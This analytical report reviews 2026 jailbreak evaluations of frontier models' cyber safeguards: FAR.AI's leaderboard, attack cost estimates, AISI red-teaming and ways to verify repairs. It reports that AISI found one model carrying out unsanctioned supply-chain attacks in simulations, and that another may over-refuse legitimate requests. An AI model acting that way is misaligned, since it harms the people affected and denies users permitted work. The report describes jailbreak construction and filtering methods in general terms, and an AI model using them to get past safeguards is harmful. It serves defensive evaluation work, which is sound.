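The four models were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, and the results date from the week of 13 July 2026. FAR.AI wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests are technical and would be harmful whatever reason the user gave, and the other half openly state a malicious aim.

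The technical cyber requests cover stolen credentials, denial-of-service attacks, network intrusion, data theft, malware, and privilege escalation. Two outside experts rated each request and largely agreed that the requests were realistic and clearly meant for misuse. Few developers would defend answering such requests, so differences in company policy are mostly not a problem for the comparison. However, none of the six topics is specifically about finding unknown flaws or writing exploits, which were the subject of the Fable 5 dispute and are central to OpenAI's threat model.

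FAR.AI built its jailbreaks by combining 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. The components allow more than 100 million valid combinations. FAR.AI drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. All the attacks were static, meaning they did not change in response to what the model did.

Running every jailbreak on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI used three stages:

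1. It tried each jailbreak on eight requests per domain and kept it for that model and domain if it worked on at least four.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 new requests per domain and again kept those that worked on at least half.
3. It ran the remaining jailbreaks on all 72 requests in the domain and called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75%, or 54 of the 72.

A jailbreak can therefore count as universal even if it works only for explosives. This definition is looser than Anthropic's, which requires the model to behave as if it had no safeguards. But it excludes a jailbreak that works on 53 of the 72 cyber requests. A jailbreak that reliably produced malware but failed on everything else would probably be eliminated in the first stage. A model may therefore have answered some harmful requests even if the reported result is "no universal jailbreak found".

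### How reliable the grading was

GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, graded each response on whether it complied, stayed on the attacker's goal, and contained enough of the harmful details FAR.AI had listed for that request. FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 responses by hand, then rechecked every case where they and the grader disagreed. Measured against the reviewed labels, the grader flagged none of the 92 harmless cyber responses and missed 5 of the 44 harmful ones (11.4%).

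The grader missed 11.4% of harmful cyber responses, so a cyber jailbreak would have to work on about 85% of requests, on average, to reach the 75% threshold. In biology the grader missed a third of harmful responses, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% on average, below the threshold. FAR.AI did record ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, so reaching the threshold was possible. But finding none in biology is weaker evidence of good safeguards than finding none in cyber.

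The hand-labelled sample came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and three older models: Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. After the review, it contained no successful jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. FAR.AI therefore knows how often its grader misses harmful answers from Gemini and Grok, but not from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Those two companies' current models ranked best, and the grader would have had to miss a great many of their harmful answers to change the ranking.

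FAR.AI's cyber results show that a model complied in detail, but FAR.AI did not run the code or test whether the answers were correct or gave an attacker any real advantage.

### Estimating the cost

FAR.AI's main cost model assumes an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit and tries combinations in random order. The attacker tests each combination on 8 requests and drops it if it works on fewer than 4. Otherwise, the attacker keeps testing it, up to a total of 103 requests, and ends the search at the first combination that passes the 75% threshold. FAR.AI chose 103 because that many requests can fairly reliably distinguish a jailbreak that works 75% of the time from one that works 85% of the time.

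The estimate is a product of four numbers:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × redundancy factor

Suppose each attempt costs 5 cents and 10% of combinations pass the short test. The attacker then makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination on average. If one combination in 50 passes both tests, the attacker needs about 875 attempts, which cost about $44.

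The redundancy factor corrects for jailbreaks that are nearly the same. If ten working jailbreaks are all versions of a single idea, they exploit only one weakness, which FAR.AI assumes takes an attacker longer to find than any one of ten different weaknesses. A factor of 2 would raise the cost in the example to about $88.

The price per attempt depends on what the developer charges, so a company could double its model's apparent robustness by doubling its prices. Pricing seems to have had a modest effect here. FAR.AI used random search to find 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok at an average of $58 each and 18 for Gemini at an average of $278 each, so it spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. Gemini's average was nearly five times as high mainly because FAR.AI found fewer jailbreaks for it.

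The estimate leaves out the cost of building the toolkit, the attacker's time, and any accounts the developer bans. FAR.AI says that for attackers without its tools, the figures indicate relative difficulty, not an actual price. When it varied the assumptions behind the estimate, such as the length of the short test, the dollar amounts changed a lot, with Grok's typical cost ranging from $120 to $925, but the order of the models stayed the same.

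### The results for cyber

FAR.AI found universal cyber jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Model | Estimated cost of a first universal cyber jailbreak | Cost if the attacker skips the short test | Plain cyber requests blocked before the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $206 | $954 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $581 | $6,200 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 | 87.5% |
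| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 | 100% |

FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), used different figures. It said that Grok and Gemini were each jailbroken for under $300, and that jailbreaking Grok in the cyber domain cost only $24. The "under $300" refers to the averages of $58 and $278 across all five domains. The $24 seems to be a similar average for cyber alone, FAR.AI's spending divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. If a fifth of the spending on Grok went on cyber, an average of $24 would mean about 30 cyber jailbreaks.

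Which of Grok's domains looks weakest depends on the measure. The announcement presents cyber as the cheapest domain to break, based on average spending. But by the estimated cost of a first jailbreak, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which FAR.AI broke Grok, at $206 compared with $102 for chemical weapons. The second measure accounts for near-duplicates and gives less weight to jailbreaks that barely pass the 75% bar, so $206 is the better estimate for someone starting with FAR.AI's toolkit.

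The average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain was $58. The announcement also said that this amount bought an attack that worked in every domain tested. That overstates the result, since FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The $14,200 figure for Fable and Sol is a statistical lower bound on cost and doesn't measure how strong either model is. FAR.AI gives the same bound for Grok's biology safeguards, so the bound can't be used to rank the models that share it. Nor does it rule out jailbreaks in FAR.AI's own pool. Finding none in 1,000 random draws is consistent with up to about 0.3% of combinations working, or 300,000 of the 100 million in the pool. The "hundredfold" spread in cost in the announcement is smaller for cyber alone. The bound for Fable and Sol is about 69 times the cost of a first jailbreak for Grok and 24 times that for Gemini,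 though the true gaps could be much larger.

Expertise made a large difference against Grok and Gemini. Of the expert red-teamer's 500 combinations, 385 were universal in at least one domain for Grok and 231 for Gemini. An attacker who picked one of the 500 at random would have a 77% chance of success against Grok, compared with 6.3% for a randomly generated combination. Against Fable and Sol, the expert's combinations produced nothing, as with random search. The domains where the expert did best against Grok and Gemini were mostly those where random search had also done best, so cheap automated tests may be enough to show a developer where its safeguards are weakest.

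### Why two models held and two did not

Without jailbreaks, all four models refused nearly all harmful cyber requests, so this test showed almost no difference between them. FAR.AI sent each of the 72 requests to each model ten times and counted it as answered if any attempt succeeded. Grok answered three requests, Sol one, and Gemini and Fable none.

The systems around the models differed much more. Anthropic blocked every plain cyber request before Fable could answer, and OpenAI blocked most of them. Google and SpaceXAI blocked none, so their models had to refuse by themselves. In biology, Google blocked nearly all the requests and SpaceXAI over 80%, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for either model. Both companies evidently knew how to block requests this way but had not done so for cyber.

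Blocking requests before the model answers is only part of the explanation. OpenAI blocked hardly any of the chemical requests at that stage, yet FAR.AI found no universal chemical jailbreak for Sol. Sol's other safeguards, whether refusal training or checks on the output, must have stopped the attacks.

In the notes to Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says the gap between domains exists partly because developers started with biology, and safeguards take about a year of work before they are ready to use. He adds that a wide safety margin costs more in cyber, because coding brings in much of the revenue and writing a rootkit (malware that hides deep inside a computer) is not very different from writing an operating system driver.

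FAR.AI's test contained no harmless requests, so the leaderboard can't show how much Fable's perfect blocking depended on also refusing legitimate requests from defenders.

### How GPT-5.6 Sol held here when AISI broke it

FAR.AI's result for Sol is consistent with AISI's finding of universal jailbreaks in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests, because a safeguard can stop every common attack and still fail against one that an expert designs for it. AISI's testers could see the safety reasoner's thinking and the wording of the policy, and could use what they learned to revise an attack. FAR.AI sent prepared attacks through the API and did not adapt them to the model. FAR.AI also probably tested Sol after OpenAI had repaired some of the weaknesses that AISI found.

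Gleave thinks a determined expert could break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within weeks, which is consistent with both results. Together, the leaderboard and AISI's findings suggest that Sol is much harder to break than Grok with widely known methods, but that skilled testers with good access can still do it.

The two groups also tested for different kinds of help. FAR.AI asked for written answers in a chat, with at most a scripted follow-up, and gave the models no tools. AISI tested whether jailbroken models could complete long agentic tasks. A chat result doesn't necessarily carry over to a coding agent. In September 2026, FAR.AI reported that an adaptive attack on Qoder CLI, a coding tool, obtained help with 27 of 30 malicious cyber requests. That test used a different product and kind of attack, so its success rate can't be compared with the leaderboard's.

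### Replies from developers and FAR.AI's own position

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said the leaderboard was not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security because jailbreaks differ in severity. This is a fair criticism of the cyber results, since FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers would help a real attacker, but it is less convincing as a defence of the safeguards. The requests were clearly malicious and Gemini refused them all when asked plainly, yet hundreds of jailbreaks got past those refusals in at least one domain. Anthropic said the results reflected its sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to a journalist's request for comment.

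FAR.AI is independent of all four companies but has worked with some of them. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes how FAR.AI tested GPT-5 with OpenAI and helped improve its safeguards. This work could affect the comparison, whether or not OpenAI paid for it, because it gave OpenAI a chance to fix the kinds of weaknesses FAR.AI looks for. GPT-5.6 might therefore resist FAR.AI's methods better than those of an equally skilled team that hasn't worked with OpenAI. But Fable 5 also withstood the attacks, so this familiarity seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between the top two models and the others.

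FAR.AI sent the four companies an unredacted report before publication so they could correct errors. It offers the same version to governments, safety institutes and established security researchers on request. Independent testers could therefore repeat at least part of the test, which is rarely possible with results in a system card.

The leaderboard covers few models. FAR.AI also tested three predecessors of these models. It again found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, but Grok 4.3's cyber safeguards failed, as Grok 4.5's did. FAR.AI promised to add major new releases as they appear. The July results don't apply to later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon, whose safeguards may be quite different.

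### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a pass mark called the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet version 1.0, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the types FAR.AI tested can reliably produce usable help with cyberattacks or weapons. In the July results, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks in the standard, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 failed.

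Failing the standard is more informative than passing it. A failure means that people can break the model with little effort, using common methods that other companies already defend against. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which FAR.AI left out of this version of the standard. FAR.AI makes the same point and calls the standard a floor.

FAR.AI argues that every developer could meet the standard because two already had. The defences it recommends are public, and include checks on a model's inputs, outputs, reasoning and internal activations. But developers would still have to build working classifiers from general descriptions. FAR.AI notes that the strongest safeguards took more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, so a company that started in July 2026 might not catch up until well into 2027.

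FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. Before they do, the standard would need a limit on false positives. Otherwise a developer could pass by blocking nearly all security work, including work by the government's own defenders. A public standard also gives developers a list of attacks to train against. FAR.AI has withheld some attacks and plans to revise the list, which should help as long as the new attacks differ in more than wording.

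### Open-weight models

The leaderboard leaves out open-weight models, but other tests have found their safeguards very weak. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported that low-skill attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain it tested, including cyberattacks. One public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft the harmful requests for its leaderboard.

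In September 2025, CAISI had reported a similar weakness in an earlier DeepSeek model. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models it tested, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models in the evaluation. CAISI and FAR.AI used different requests and attacks, so the rise from 94% to nearly 100% doesn't show that DeepSeek's safeguards got worse. The 94% and 8% figures are more comparable because they come from the same evaluation.

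These tests show how the model responds to prompts, but someone who has downloaded the weights can also retrain it so that it no longer refuses. They can run it without any classifiers, and nobody can ban their account. If the developer fixes a weakness in the next version, people can still use the old copies that have it.

Resistance to jailbreaks therefore matters much less for an open-weight model. Suppose one such model resists 95% of jailbreaks and another resists 5%, but a skilled user can remove either model's refusals in an hour. The first model offers better protection against a beginner using the developer's website, but the two are equally exposed to anyone who can retrain them. Evaluators could instead measure how much time and computing power it takes to remove the refusals, how much of the model's ability survives, and what the altered model can do. The last is a capability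 test, and its result may come close to the capability an attacker would actually have.

FAR.AI has broken each frontier open-weight model within a few hours of testing, according to Cognitive Revolution. It left these models out of the leaderboard's first version while it worked out a fair standard for them. Gleave is hopeful about excluding dangerous material from the training data and about training refusals that are hard to remove. Excluding material seems likely to work less well for cyber than for biology. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general model, but a model needs much of the same knowledge to write exploits as it does to write and repair software.

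Open-weight models also affect how much the leaderboard's ranking matters. FAR.AI argues that an attacker will try other models if one refuses, so the weakest safeguards determine how safe everyone is. That is true only if the model with the weakest safeguards is capable enough for the attack. If an open-weight model without refusals can do the same work as Grok 4.5, jailbreaking Grok gives an attacker little extra. If Grok can do something that no open-weight model can, the $206 price of jailbreaking it is a much bigger concern. FAR.AI measured only the price, so a reader needs capability results for the same models to know which case applies.

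Gleave expects that if all American developers adopted the best current safeguards, most of the remaining misuse risk would move to open-weight models, which come mainly from China. A leaderboard of closed models could then show every developer passing while attackers used open-weight models instead.

### What broader indexes add

*Toward a safer future* (2026), from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, tests harmless requests as well as harmful ones, which FAR.AI's method does not. The company launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The index combines five evaluations, including one about cybersecurity and another about whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. Each model's score combines the share of harmful requests it refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals.

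A model can't get a top score by refusing everything, but models that behave differently can get the same score. If refusals count twice as much as answers, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones scores 89.3, and so does a model that refuses 85% and answers 98%. A security team would probably prefer the second model, while an official worried about serious misuse would prefer the first. Readers who care about cyber should look for the two rates on the cyber evaluation and ignore the overall score.

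The index starts with harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. The right answer is therefore clear, but the index leaves out most of the difficult decisions in cybersecurity, such as whether to write an exploit for someone who says they are a penetration tester. A model could score very well on the index even if its policy on dual-use work is far too loose or far too strict.

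Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own services. It runs open-weight models itself, without separate safety classifiers, to imitate a motivated attacker who would not switch them on. The comparison is realistic for that attacker, but it isn't a like-for-like test of refusal training. A company that uses an open-weight model through a well-protected hosting service may get better protection than the score suggests.

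The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tests models on the same requests with and without a jailbreak. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) defines its main measure, the Resilience Gap, as the drop in the share of safe responses when the jailbreak is added. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports an average drop of 19.81 percentage points across 39 text models, 35 of which received a lower safety grade under attack.

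The gap between a model's safety rates with and without a jailbreak helps separate the jailbreak's effect from the model's ordinary failures, but it is a poor way to rank models. A model that falls from 95% safe to 75% under a jailbreak has a gap of 20 points, while one that falls from 40% to 35% has a gap of 5. The second model looks more resilient because it already gave unsafe answers without a jailbreak. The four models FAR.AI tested answered so few cyber requests without a jailbreak that this problem would hardly affect them.

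The MLCommons results also can't be used to choose between developers. For the draft version, Goel and colleagues tested only open-weight models and published the results without naming the models. Their examples of hazards include violent crime, weapons and hate, but not cyberattacks. MLCommons planned a fuller version with public leaderboards for early 2026.

The security company Gray Swan publishes its own test results for more recent models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. According to the tracker, a single jailbreak attempt has a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini's figure for biological weapons is 6.2%. These results suggest that Gemini 4 Neon resists most single attempts in those two domains, but they are weak evidence about cyber. In FAR.AI's July test, the older Gemini 3.1 Pro had no universal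 jailbreaks in biology, but its cyber safeguards failed.

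## Comparing successive releases and checking repairs

FAR.AI's leaderboard compares four companies in a single week of July 2026. To tell whether safeguards are improving, a reader needs results for several releases from the same company. OpenAI has published such results for a series of releases, from GPT-5.5 in April to GPT-6 Astra in September. The safeguards section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests by private organisations and by OpenAI, but none by AISI or CAISI.

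The table lists the main tests of cyber safeguards and marks what is missing. It doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so it can't show whether anything changed with those later models.

| Model | Date (2026) | Evaluator | Access | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April | AISI | Not stated | 6 hours of expert work | Universal jailbreak found, final repair not verified |
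| GPT-5.5 | April | Outside red-teamers for OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Jailbreaks found, and verified high-severity ones blocked at launch |
| GPT-5.6 | July | AISI | Monitor's reasoning, policy wording, live labels | Often hours per jailbreak, total not stated | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
| GPT-5.6 | July | Four private organisations | Monitor's reasoning, live labels | More than a month | Number found not stated, all mitigated according to OpenAI |
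| GPT-6 Astra | September | Four private organisations | Blocking decisions at several stages | Not stated | None that met OpenAI's criteria |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | OpenAI | Model's reasoning, safeguard policies | At least 200,000 GPU hours | New jailbreaks found and mitigated |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | US government, AISI, private organisations, Anthropic | Varied | Thousands of hours combined | No universal jailbreak found |
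| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | AISI | None before release | None before release | No result |
| Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | July | FAR.AI | Ordinary API | 1,500 fixed jailbreaks | No universal cyber jailbreak found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 | July | FAR.AI | Ordinary API | 1,500 fixed jailbreaks | Universal cyber jailbreaks found |

### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6

OpenAI reports that AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took six hours of expert work. A configuration problem then prevented AISI from checking whether OpenAI's final safeguards stopped the jailbreak.

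CAISI also tested GPT-5.5 before release, but to measure the model's capability. Whenever the launch version refused, the testers switched to a version with fewer refusals, so the results provide no evidence about how hard the refusals are to defeat.

For GPT-5.6, AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds in which AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and AISI attacked again. According to OpenAI, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours.

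The reported times to a jailbreak, "six hours" and "often within hours", can't be used to rank GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. AISI's testers had already practised on GPT-5.5, and with GPT-5.6 they could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact policy. OpenAI doesn't describe their access to GPT-5.5's safeguards. GPT-5.6 could have been no harder to break, or it could have been much harder and still been broken within hours because the team was better informed.

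In OpenAI's own tests without the production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. But OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. OpenAI later explained that it had put most of its work on GPT-5.6's robustness into the system around the model, so a test of the model alone leaves out the part that changed most.

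The tenfold figure is still hard to interpret as a gain in resistance. If OpenAI had run the old and new safeguards on the same traffic, a tenfold rise would mean that the old ones blocked at most a tenth of what now counts as potentially harmful, since the new ones can't block more than all of it. Either the old safeguards missed at least 90% of that activity, or OpenAI used to permit much of it.

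The second explanation probably accounts for much of the rise. OpenAI says the reasoning monitor for GPT-5.6 performed about as well as GPT-5.5's in offline tests, so the monitor had not become ten times better at recognising misuse. The new activation classifiers could have sent it more conversations to check. OpenAI also describes GPT-5.6's safeguards as deliberately conservative and expects to reduce their effect on benign users later. If it does, blocked activity could fall even if the model were no easier to jailbreak.

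### What the 91.5% refusal rate measures

The evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attacks uses a fixed set of prompts, which OpenAI ran without the production classifiers. Attacker models such as GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained to find attacks, wrote the prompts. OpenAI later added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna:

| Model | Cyber attacks refused | 95% confidence interval |
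|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 51.9–62.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 53.9–64.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 88.4–94.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 75.4–83.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 83.8–90.5% |

The intervals for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overlap almost completely, which fits OpenAI's statement that the two models are similarly robust. Astra's interval is far above both, so its lead can't be due to luck in the choice of prompts.

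However, a biased choice of prompts could explain some of it. OpenAI had told the attacker models to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Suppose two models each fall to a different, random 10% of all possible attacks. If the testers build their set only from attacks that beat the first model, the first model will refuse none of them and the second will refuse about 90%, so the second will look far stronger even though the two are equally easy to break.

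OpenAI's set can't be that extreme, since the older models refused more than half of the prompts. The company acknowledges that the older models' low scores are expected and don't represent ordinary traffic. But the gap between Sol and Astra could be smaller than 32.5 percentage points on attacks designed equally for both.

Astra might also have learned to recognise its training attackers, so OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data. It published only the combined refusal rate of 91.5%, but even if Astra refused every prompt from the familiar attackers, it must have refused at least 83% of the others. Astra had therefore learned something that carried over to at least one new attacker, although OpenAI built that attacker too and may have based it on some of the same ideas.

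Astra also improved in a separate test where automated attackers conversed with the model and changed tactics in response to its answers. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained against. When an attacker is allowed *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This test imitates a persistent attacker better than a fixed list of prompts does.

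OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol the same set of safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and found their cyber capabilities about equal, but GPT-6 Sol's refusal rate was about 21 points higher. This suggests that the improvement came from how OpenAI trained the GPT-6 models to refuse, and that a model doesn't need Astra's cyber skills to benefit from that training.

GPT-6 Luna is the least capable of the three GPT-6 models, yet it refused more attacks than GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Higher jailbreak scores therefore don't necessarily mean that Luna has better judgement.

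The ranking also changes with the kind of request. OpenAI scores its models' safety from 0 to 1 on cyber conversations drawn from real use. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 0.983 on these, slightly higher than Astra's 0.970. Astra scored higher in the most realistic of the simulated agentic tasks, at 0.997 to Sol's 0.985. These differences are small, and OpenAI gives no confidence intervals for them. Neither result shows the large improvement seen in the jailbreak test, so training against jailbreaks seems to have helped mainly with jailbreaks.

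### Attacks on the complete Astra system

Four private organisations attacked Astra with its safeguards running, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. In the equivalent tests of GPT-5.6, private testers found problems that OpenAI needed to fix before launch. This difference is the best outside evidence that Astra is harder to break than GPT-5.6, but the criteria and the testers' access also changed between the two sets of tests.

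For GPT-5.6, a jailbreak passed the first check if it produced prohibited output on multiple examples. For Astra, testers had to show that a jailbreak unlocked behaviour OpenAI's policies block, and OpenAI then measured how much of its ability the jailbroken model kept. The first cyber screening used a small part of ExploitBench, which covers only flaws in one browser engine, so a jailbreak that helped with ransomware or stolen passwords but not with browser exploits might not have passed. OpenAI doesn't report how many jailbreaks failed to meet the criteria, or how long the organisations spent looking for them.

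ExploitBench is useful here because Astra scores 100% on it even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. If an attack gets no exploits out of Astra, either the safeguards probably stopped the attack or the jailbreak badly damaged the model's performance. On a harder benchmark, the model might have been unable to do the task even without safeguards.

The private testers also seem to have had less access than before. In the GPT-5.6 tests, they could read the safety monitor's chain of thought. OpenAI says the Astra testers got feedback on blocking decisions at different stages, but doesn't mention the monitor's reasoning. If they couldn't read that reasoning, a failed search is weaker evidence than it would have been in July.

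OpenAI's own red team did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. Much of the team's work used the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies. OpenAI may have fixed these jailbreaks before the private organisations began testing, or the organisations may have missed them because they could see less. In the second case, their result would reflect their limited access more than Astra's resistance to jailbreaks.

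The computing figures for the two releases aren't comparable either. OpenAI reported more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated attacks on GPT-5.6 and an estimated 200,000 for Astra. The Astra figure covers one measured portion of the work and counts only the computing used by the model under attack. OpenAI also says its newer automated attackers are more effective with the same amount of computing. Astra may well have faced the harder test despite the smaller number.

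The most informative missing result is a test of Astra's cyber safeguards by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose testers jailbroke GPT-5.6 in every round. AISI did study Astra in September, and reports that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target the software that other programs depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. But that study examined what Astra does without permission, not whether a misuser can get past its safeguards. AISI's list of its own publications up to late October doesn't announce a safeguard test. AISI could still have done one, since its safeguard findings often appear only in developers' system cards.

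### Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI

Anthropic reported that AISI and the other testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 may have been harder to break than GPT-5.6, but this result does not establish that, because AISI had only a short time to test and Anthropic's stricter definition of a universal jailbreak may have excluded attacks of a kind that counted against GPT-5.6.

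Anthropic's later releases are harder to compare with earlier ones because AISI did not help test the 5.1 model before release. If the private firms that tested it found fewer jailbreaks than the earlier testers did, the cause could be better safeguards or the loss of AISI's expertise.

The table's only results for Google and SpaceXAI come from FAR.AI. FAR.AI tested just one Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so there is no trend to report. It tested two generations of Grok, and the cyber safeguards of both failed.

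FAR.AI usefully applied the same method to each generation, but its test was too easy for some models to show whether they had improved. It found no universal jailbreaks for either generation of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. AISI's tests of OpenAI's models have the opposite problem, since AISI broke both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. When every version passes or every version fails, evaluators can show progress only if they also report a measure such as time or cost.

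### How to verify a repair

A developer who says a jailbreak is fixed may mean only that the original prompt no longer works. To verify the repair, a tester should first rerun the attack on the unrepaired version. If the attack no longer works there, something else has changed, such as the test software or the model's settings, and the attack's failure on the repaired version doesn't show that the repair worked.

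The tester also needs enough attempts. If a jailbreak worked on 10% of attempts before the repair and the repair did nothing, 20 new attempts would still all fail about 12% of the time. The tester needs 29 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. A jailbreak that used to work every time needs far fewer, so every repair report should include the original success rate.

The repaired version must be the one that customers use. The configuration problem with GPT-5.5 shows how easily this can go wrong. A company may also sell one model through several products, and a repair could be active in only some of them. When OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, it sent the same requests through dots and its coding product, Codex. The safeguards blocked 92% of exploit development and red-teaming requests in both. For high-risk cyber activity, they blocked 87.5% in dots and 85% in Codex.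 Repeating this comparison with jailbroken requests would show whether a repair reached both products.

Next, the tester should vary the attack, because a classifier trained on a few examples may have learned their wording rather than the method behind them. A good way to check is to write a set of variants and give the developer only half. If the repair stops 99% of the variants the developer saw but only 60% of the rest, 60% is the better estimate of how well it will work against attackers. The variants should differ in structure, such as how they divide up the task, because small changes of wording are the easiest for a classifier to handle.

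OpenAI says that systematic variations of established attacks produced no successful exploits on Astra. Testing variations is more useful than retesting the original attacks alone, but OpenAI doesn't publish how many there were or how much they differed. It also doesn't report a success rate for Astra's newly discovered jailbreaks after mitigation, and says it is still testing the mitigations against adapted attacks.

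Skilled testers should also get time to find a way around the repair, as AISI did with GPT-5.6. The time they take in each round can indicate how many jailbreaks are left. Suppose a system has only three, all equally easy to find, and testers need four hours on average to find the first. After the developer fixes it, finding the second should take about six hours, and after another repair the last should take about twelve. If the system has 100 jailbreaks, two repairs barely change the average. Search times that stay about the same from round to round suggest that many jailbreaks remain, or that the testers are improving enough to offset the repairs.

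AISI found new universal jailbreaks after each set of changes to GPT-5.6, which is consistent with many remaining. OpenAI doesn't report how long each round took, so readers can't tell whether finding jailbreaks was getting harder. Those times would be easy to publish and would reveal nothing about how the attacks worked.

OpenAI says it had mitigated all of the private organisations' findings on GPT-5.6 before launch. For AISI's jailbreaks, it says only that it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" them, which leaves open whether every repair succeeded. OpenAI does not say that either group of testers confirmed the final repairs.

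Testers need to rerun old attacks after every update, because a change made for another reason can make a repaired jailbreak work again. This is a particular risk when a developer loosens its safeguards to reduce false positives, as OpenAI intends to do for GPT-5.6 and Astra. For Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and found "no material regressions". The cyber jailbreaks among them produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench.

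When an old jailbreak fails on a new model, the result is reassuring but not very strong evidence that the safeguards have improved. Attackers often tune a jailbreak to one model's behavior, so it may fail on the next one anyway. An attacker would try adjusting it before giving up, so the tester should do the same and record how long the adjustment takes. If an attack took six hours to invent but only 20 minutes to adapt, the underlying weakness is still there.

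Finally, the tester should check what else the repair blocks. OpenAI's CyberGym results for GPT-5.6 lacked a score for plain requests with the final safeguards on, but OpenAI has since published figures for a related task, creating a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real:

| Model | Exploit tasks completed with standard access | Completed with Daybreak Blue access |
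|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 92% |

Daybreak Blue is a tier of OpenAI's trusted access programme for vetted defenders. An ordinary user who openly asks for an exploit will almost never get one from either model. The safeguards therefore block the task itself, whether or not they detect signs of a jailbreak. This makes them harder to evade by disguising the request differently, but most defenders need verified access to do this work.

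### Has resistance improved?

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol". This claim is well supported for the model's own refusals. The difference is large and extends to attackers that OpenAI kept out of training, and GPT-6 Sol shows a similar improvement with the safeguards around it unchanged.

The case is weaker for the complete product, which is what an attacker faces. Between July and September, OpenAI changed the model, the monitoring of risky accounts, the criteria for a reportable jailbreak and apparently the testers' access. Any of these changes could have reduced the number of jailbreaks found. Some of the safeguard changes apply only to accounts that OpenAI has already assessed as higher risk. For those accounts, Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests and the monitoring covers more context. A test from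 a new account wouldn't measure this protection, and an attacker who keeps opening new accounts might avoid it.

Testers could separate these causes by running old and new attacks on both old and new safeguards. With invented success rates, the results might look like this:

| | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks from the old test | 60% | 5% |
| Attacks from the new test | 90% | 50% |

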